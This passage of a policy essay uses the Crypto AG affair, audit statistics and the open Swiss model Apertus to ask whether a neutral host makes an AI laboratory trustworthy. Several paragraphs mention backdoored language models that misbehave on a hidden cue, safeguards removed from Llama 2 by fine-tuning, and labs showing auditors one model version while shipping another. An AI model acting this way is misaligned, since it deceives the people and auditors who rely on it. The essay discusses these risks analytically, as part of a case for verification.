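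The rumours became public after Hans Bühler, a salesman for the company whom Iran had accused of spying, came home in January 1993 from nine months in an Iranian prison. The following year the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could report manipulation, and the rest had only heard of it. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, but closed the inquiry in May 1995 without identifying the owners. Two years later, at the company's request, they gave it a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

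The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It wanted to read foreign messages itself and gathered technical information to do so, later with the Americans' consent. GPDel found that Switzerland gained valuable intelligence in this way. It also held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did, because the Swiss and American services acted by agreement.

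At any one time, only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew the secret. They did not tell the army's leadership, and no defence minister learned of the operation until 2019. Nobody told GPDel either, although it had followed the police inquiry in 1994 and held hearings on cryptography in 2007 and 2009. In 2017 the director of the intelligence service refused even to accept a written note about the operation. If a foreign ambassador had asked the Swiss defence minister about Crypto AG in 2005, the minister could have sincerely given a false assurance.

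The truth might never have come out, because the service had destroyed many of its older files. GPDel called it a stroke of luck that the ones on Crypto AG had survived, in a disused command bunker. A former federal judge, Niklaus Oberholzer, also wrote a secret account of about 90 pages. Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss Federal Council's formal reply, explains that the government declined to read this account because GPDel would show it only to the defence minister.

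### Whether Switzerland broke the law of neutrality

The Federal Council denied any breach of the Hague Convention. It argued that the article on equal treatment of belligerents covers only restrictions that a neutral state imposes on them, and Switzerland had imposed none.

Two lawyers who studied the case found the question less simple. Sassòli (2021), in *Die schweizerische Neutralität und der Fall Crypto AG*, considers the law so outdated that it is very hard to apply to such conduct. He thinks one can argue that Switzerland violated its duty of impartiality, but only if a customer was at war with the United States while receiving machines or services from the company. Rodriguez, a lawyer at the Swiss foreign ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks a violation unlikely. But he says there would have been one if the company delivered or maintained rigged machines in Yugoslavia around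 the Kosovo war of 1999, or in Iraq around the invasion of 2003. He considers both cases improbable but cannot exclude them.

The lawyers were more critical of the affair's effect on neutrality policy. Sassòli thinks the intelligence service seriously endangered the credibility of Swiss neutrality. The Federal Council replied that it had not damaged the country's credibility, because hardly any foreign government had reacted.

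The lack of protest is weak evidence for the government's view. Some countries may have suspected the company all along, and others had little wish to publicize that foreigners had been reading their messages for decades. Even if foreign trust in Switzerland survived intact, that would not show the trust was well placed.

### Why the Swiss received sound machines

GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. Swiss specialists could inspect the machines and even influence their design. GPDel thinks this is possible only when the supplier develops and builds its products in Switzerland.

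So even a thorough Swiss inspection of Swiss machines would have revealed nothing about the ones a foreign government had bought. An AI laboratory could deceive people in the same way by letting its host test one version of a model and sending another version abroad. To check a model, a foreign government would have to test the copy it used.

Another Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to Swiss customers, including UBS, the country's largest bank, and several federal agencies, among them the intelligence services. Swissinfo reports that the authorities noticed the problem only in the mid-2000s, and that the American National Security Agency had contacted the firm through one of its consultants in 1989. UBS said it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed. According to SecurityWeek, the Swiss broadcaster SRF concluded that Omnisec also sold manipulated equipment to foreign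 governments and armies. The federal agencies had advantages that foreign customers lacked, including a supplier in their own country and specialists to examine its products, but still took years to notice the problem.

After the Crypto AG affair, GPDel recommended that the government buy no encryption from foreign suppliers. The Federal Council called this barely practical, since officials use iPhones and the Swiss government cannot inspect Apple. It agreed that Swiss firms have some advantages, such as staff the state can vet. But it saw almost no benefit in secret Swiss designs over open-source ones, whose code anyone can read, because somebody has to check that either kind works as intended.

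### Why an address is weak evidence

Companies and organisations on Swiss soil benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, and GPDel found that this gives foreign intelligence services a reason to use them as cover. Greater trust in a neutral address therefore also makes it more useful for deceiving people.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 AI laboratories, of which 300 are independent and 700 are covertly controlled. An outsider who knows nothing else about a laboratory should put the chance that it is independent at 30 percent. If 20 percent of the independent laboratories choose a neutral country, and 30 percent of the controlled ones do so for cover, neutral countries will have 60 independent laboratories and 210 controlled ones. Learning that a laboratory has a neutral address should then lower the outsider's estimate to 60 in 270, or about 22 percent.

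Passing an audit can be much better evidence of independence than having an office in Geneva, because it is harder for a controlled laboratory to pass an audit than to rent an office. Suppose 95 percent of independent laboratories pass, and 20 percent of controlled ones fool the auditors. Of the original 1,000 laboratories, 285 of the 300 independent ones and 140 of the 700 controlled ones would pass. A laboratory that passes would therefore have a 67 percent chance of being independent (285 out of 425).

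| What the outsider learns | Share of independent laboratories | Share of controlled laboratories | Chance of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| It has a neutral address | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| It has passed an audit | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Both | 19% | 6% | 58% |

Passing the audit is strong evidence of independence because independent laboratories pass 4.75 times as often as controlled ones (95 ÷ 20). The last row assumes that an audit works equally well wherever the laboratory is.

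Nobody knows the real shares, and a defender of neutrality could assume instead that independent laboratories choose neutral countries more often than controlled ones do. If 30 percent of independent laboratories and 20 percent of controlled ones chose a neutral country, a neutral address would raise the chance that a laboratory is independent to 39 percent. That is a much smaller gain than the audit provides. A government that stakes its security on a laboratory would need far better odds than either the address or the audit gives.

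The audit might also miss more controlled laboratories than the example assumes. The army's signals office examined a machine and the police interviewed 21 people, but neither could establish the truth about Crypto AG. If an audit passed 60 percent of controlled laboratories instead of 20 percent, a pass would raise the chance that a laboratory is independent from 30 percent to only 40 percent.

A second audit with the original success rates would raise the chance from 67 to 91 percent, but only if the two teams' mistakes were independent. If both teams relied on documents the laboratory had chosen, the same forgery could fool both.

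### What outsiders can check in Apertus

A laboratory can also publish its work and let people examine it for themselves. Switzerland has tried this with the language model Apertus. ETH Zurich, its sister institute EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the model on the Alps supercomputer and launched it in September 2025.

Many companies call a model open when they release only its weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. The Apertus team also opened the training data, code and development process to inspection (CSCS, 2026). The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a permissive licence lets anyone use either, including for business.

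This lets outsiders settle several questions without taking anybody's word. A newspaper can search the data for its own articles. A researcher in Delhi can measure how much of the text is in Hindi, and one in Beijing can look for signs that somebody removed Chinese sources. Any of them can change the model and see what happens.

A ministry can also run Apertus on its own computers, so it does not have to send its documents to Switzerland or trust anyone there to keep them secret. The canton of Ticino has a version of the smaller model that a local company adapted to translate the canton's texts. The canton's officials will notice if the translations are bad, so in O'Neill's terms, they can judge the model at the particular task they need it for.

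In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, says he hopes to provide a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. Openness is good evidence of honesty, since a team with something to hide would rarely publish its training data, but it doesn't make a model competent. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, writes that some early users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it failed the most basic questions.

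Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it can work with more than text, reason through problems and handle longer documents. Ibrahim reports that the model had passed four million downloads within a year and was closing the gap with its rivals, but still struggled to compete because of weaknesses on key tasks.

Much of the gap comes from scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a fragment of a word that the model reads. The developers trained the first large Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly six million billion billion operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). That is about a third of what is thought to have been needed for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years before Apertus. Outsiders can see more of Apertus than of almost any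 other model of its size, but they can learn little from it about what the most capable systems can do.

### What openness cannot show

Somebody has to check the training text, and at normal speed a person would need more than 80,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Software can search the text for names or phrases, but an investigator has to know what to look for. The surest test would be to train the model again from the published recipe and compare the results. That would take millions of hours of chip time, which the governments with the most reason to worry often can't afford.

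Outsiders with full access to a model may still miss a hidden flaw. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that the person who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a weakness that no feasible test will find, even if the tester has all the weights. Two years later, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the larger models. Apertus shows no sign of such tampering, and its open data and code would make tampering riskier to attempt.

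Openness also reveals only what a laboratory chooses to publish. A laboratory could publish one model and build another in secret for an army. It could publish every result and still choose its projects to please a donor. And someone who uses a model through a website cannot easily confirm that the company is running the published version.

Hardin's account requires outsiders to judge a laboratory's motives, and for that they need a different kind of record: the names of its owners and donors, its contracts, its supply agreements and any outside jobs its directors hold. If Crypto AG had been required to publish who ultimately owned it, the operation could hardly have survived. This information usually costs much less to publish than a model, and far more people can understand it.

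### Openness and dangerous models

A laboratory that built a frontier model could not safely follow the Apertus team in publishing the model's weights, because it could not recall them and anyone could remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 worth of computing. If a model could help someone design a virus or attack a power grid, publishing it would let foreign governments check that the laboratory was honest, but would also make it available to any criminal with the hardware to run it.

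People disagree about where the danger begins. Apertus is far from the frontier, but by the estimate above, its larger version used about six times the computing power that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for any model. Supporters of open models reply that people learn to defend themselves by studying systems freely, and that secrecy leaves a few companies to judge their own work. Their case is strong when similar models are already on the internet, since one more adds little danger, but much weaker for the first model with a given dangerous ability, because defenders may need months to prepare.

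IIASA avoided this conflict by doing no secret research, and a laboratory that only tests models could come close to that. It could publish its methods in most fields and its results in nearly all, though a detailed test for biological weapons might teach someone how to make them. A laboratory with a frontier model would have to withhold the model, which is what outsiders most want to inspect. It could still publish its finances, rules and contracts, since none of these would help anyone build a weapon.

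### Audits by people who keep secrets

An outside audit partly makes up for the public's inability to see inside a laboratory. A few inspectors get access and report whether the laboratory is doing what it claims. Sceptics must then trust the inspectors instead of the laboratory, which is an improvement only if they have better reasons to trust the inspectors.

A British experiment with Huawei shows what such an audit can achieve. From 2010 the Chinese company paid for a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined its telecommunications equipment. A board chaired by a British cybersecurity official supervised the work. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. The examiners had found serious defects in Huawei's software, though British officials did not attribute these to interference by the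 Chinese state. They had also struggled to confirm that the code they examined was the code running on British networks.

The audit gave Britain much better information than Huawei's promises could have, and it found carelessness rather than the spying many people had expected. Even so, in 2020, after American sanctions had cut off Huawei's supply of chips, the government ordered telephone companies to remove the firm's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions influenced that decision more than the audit's findings did.

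Nuclear inspectors have also tried to verify a secret without learning it. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began to develop instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. The instruments would show only a pass or a fail, because the full measurements might have revealed a warhead's design. Each side had to worry about who built the instrument. The owner of the plutonium feared it might leak secrets, and the inspectors feared it might show a pass whatever was in the container. The three parties finished the project in 2002 without putting the system into regular use.

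An AI laboratory could apply this experience. The sceptical governments should choose the auditors, so that the team might include both an American and a Chinese expert. The auditors should decide for themselves which files to open and which copy of a model to test. They could then publish a digital fingerprint of that copy, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anybody alters it. A hospital that later received the model could recalculate the fingerprint to check whether it had the version that passed the audit.

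A mixed team would itself be a security risk, and the American government might refuse to let a laboratory full of American chips admit Chinese inspectors. Someone the laboratory does not control would also need to pay the auditors. A new laboratory that passes its first inspection could still be captured later, so it will need another inspection every year or two. The Americans and Germans took over Crypto AG roughly two decades after it started making machines in Switzerland.

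### How far one company's history applies

Crypto AG may seem a poor guide to a public laboratory. It was a private company with hidden owners that sold secret equipment to governments, in an industry that spies have always wanted to penetrate. A publicly funded laboratory with a published charter and researchers from many countries would be much harder to take over unnoticed. Thousands of other Swiss companies and institutions have never been fronts for anyone, and two bad cipher firms are no reason to suspect CERN or the Red Cross.

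Most of this is right. The case gives no basis for estimating how many Swiss laboratories are under covert control, which is why the percentages above had to be invented. But one company that operated under foreign intelligence services for 48 years is enough to refute the claim that a neutral host keeps such control out.

Dismissing the affair as a relic of the Cold War is less convincing, because the Swiss intelligence service learned the secret only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the operation continued for another 25 years. The service's director told GPDel in November 2019 that the relevant events belonged to the Cold War and had no bearing on the present, but GPDel concluded the opposite from the files.

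AI may also attract spies for the same reason that cipher machines did. Governments, banks and hospitals enter confidential questions and documents into AI systems. An intelligence service that controlled a popular model and the computers it ran on could read all of them. Spies would therefore have much more to gain from a laboratory that served many governments from its own data centre than from one that published models for others to run.

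Public ownership would not remove the problem either, because outsiders would then have to rely on the Swiss state. In this case one part of that state misled another for a quarter of a century. GPDel also points out that Swiss law still allows the country's intelligence service and a foreign partner to jointly use a company in Switzerland to gather information about other countries. In 2021 the Federal Council agreed to define which operations it wants to be told about and which it wants to approve itself. That should make it harder to hide operations from ministers, but it would do little to reassure the countries under surveillance.

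Parliament could go further for a neutral laboratory and forbid any intelligence service, Swiss or foreign, from using it. Foreign governments would then have a clear legal promise, but they would still need to send their own inspectors to find out whether the Swiss were keeping it.
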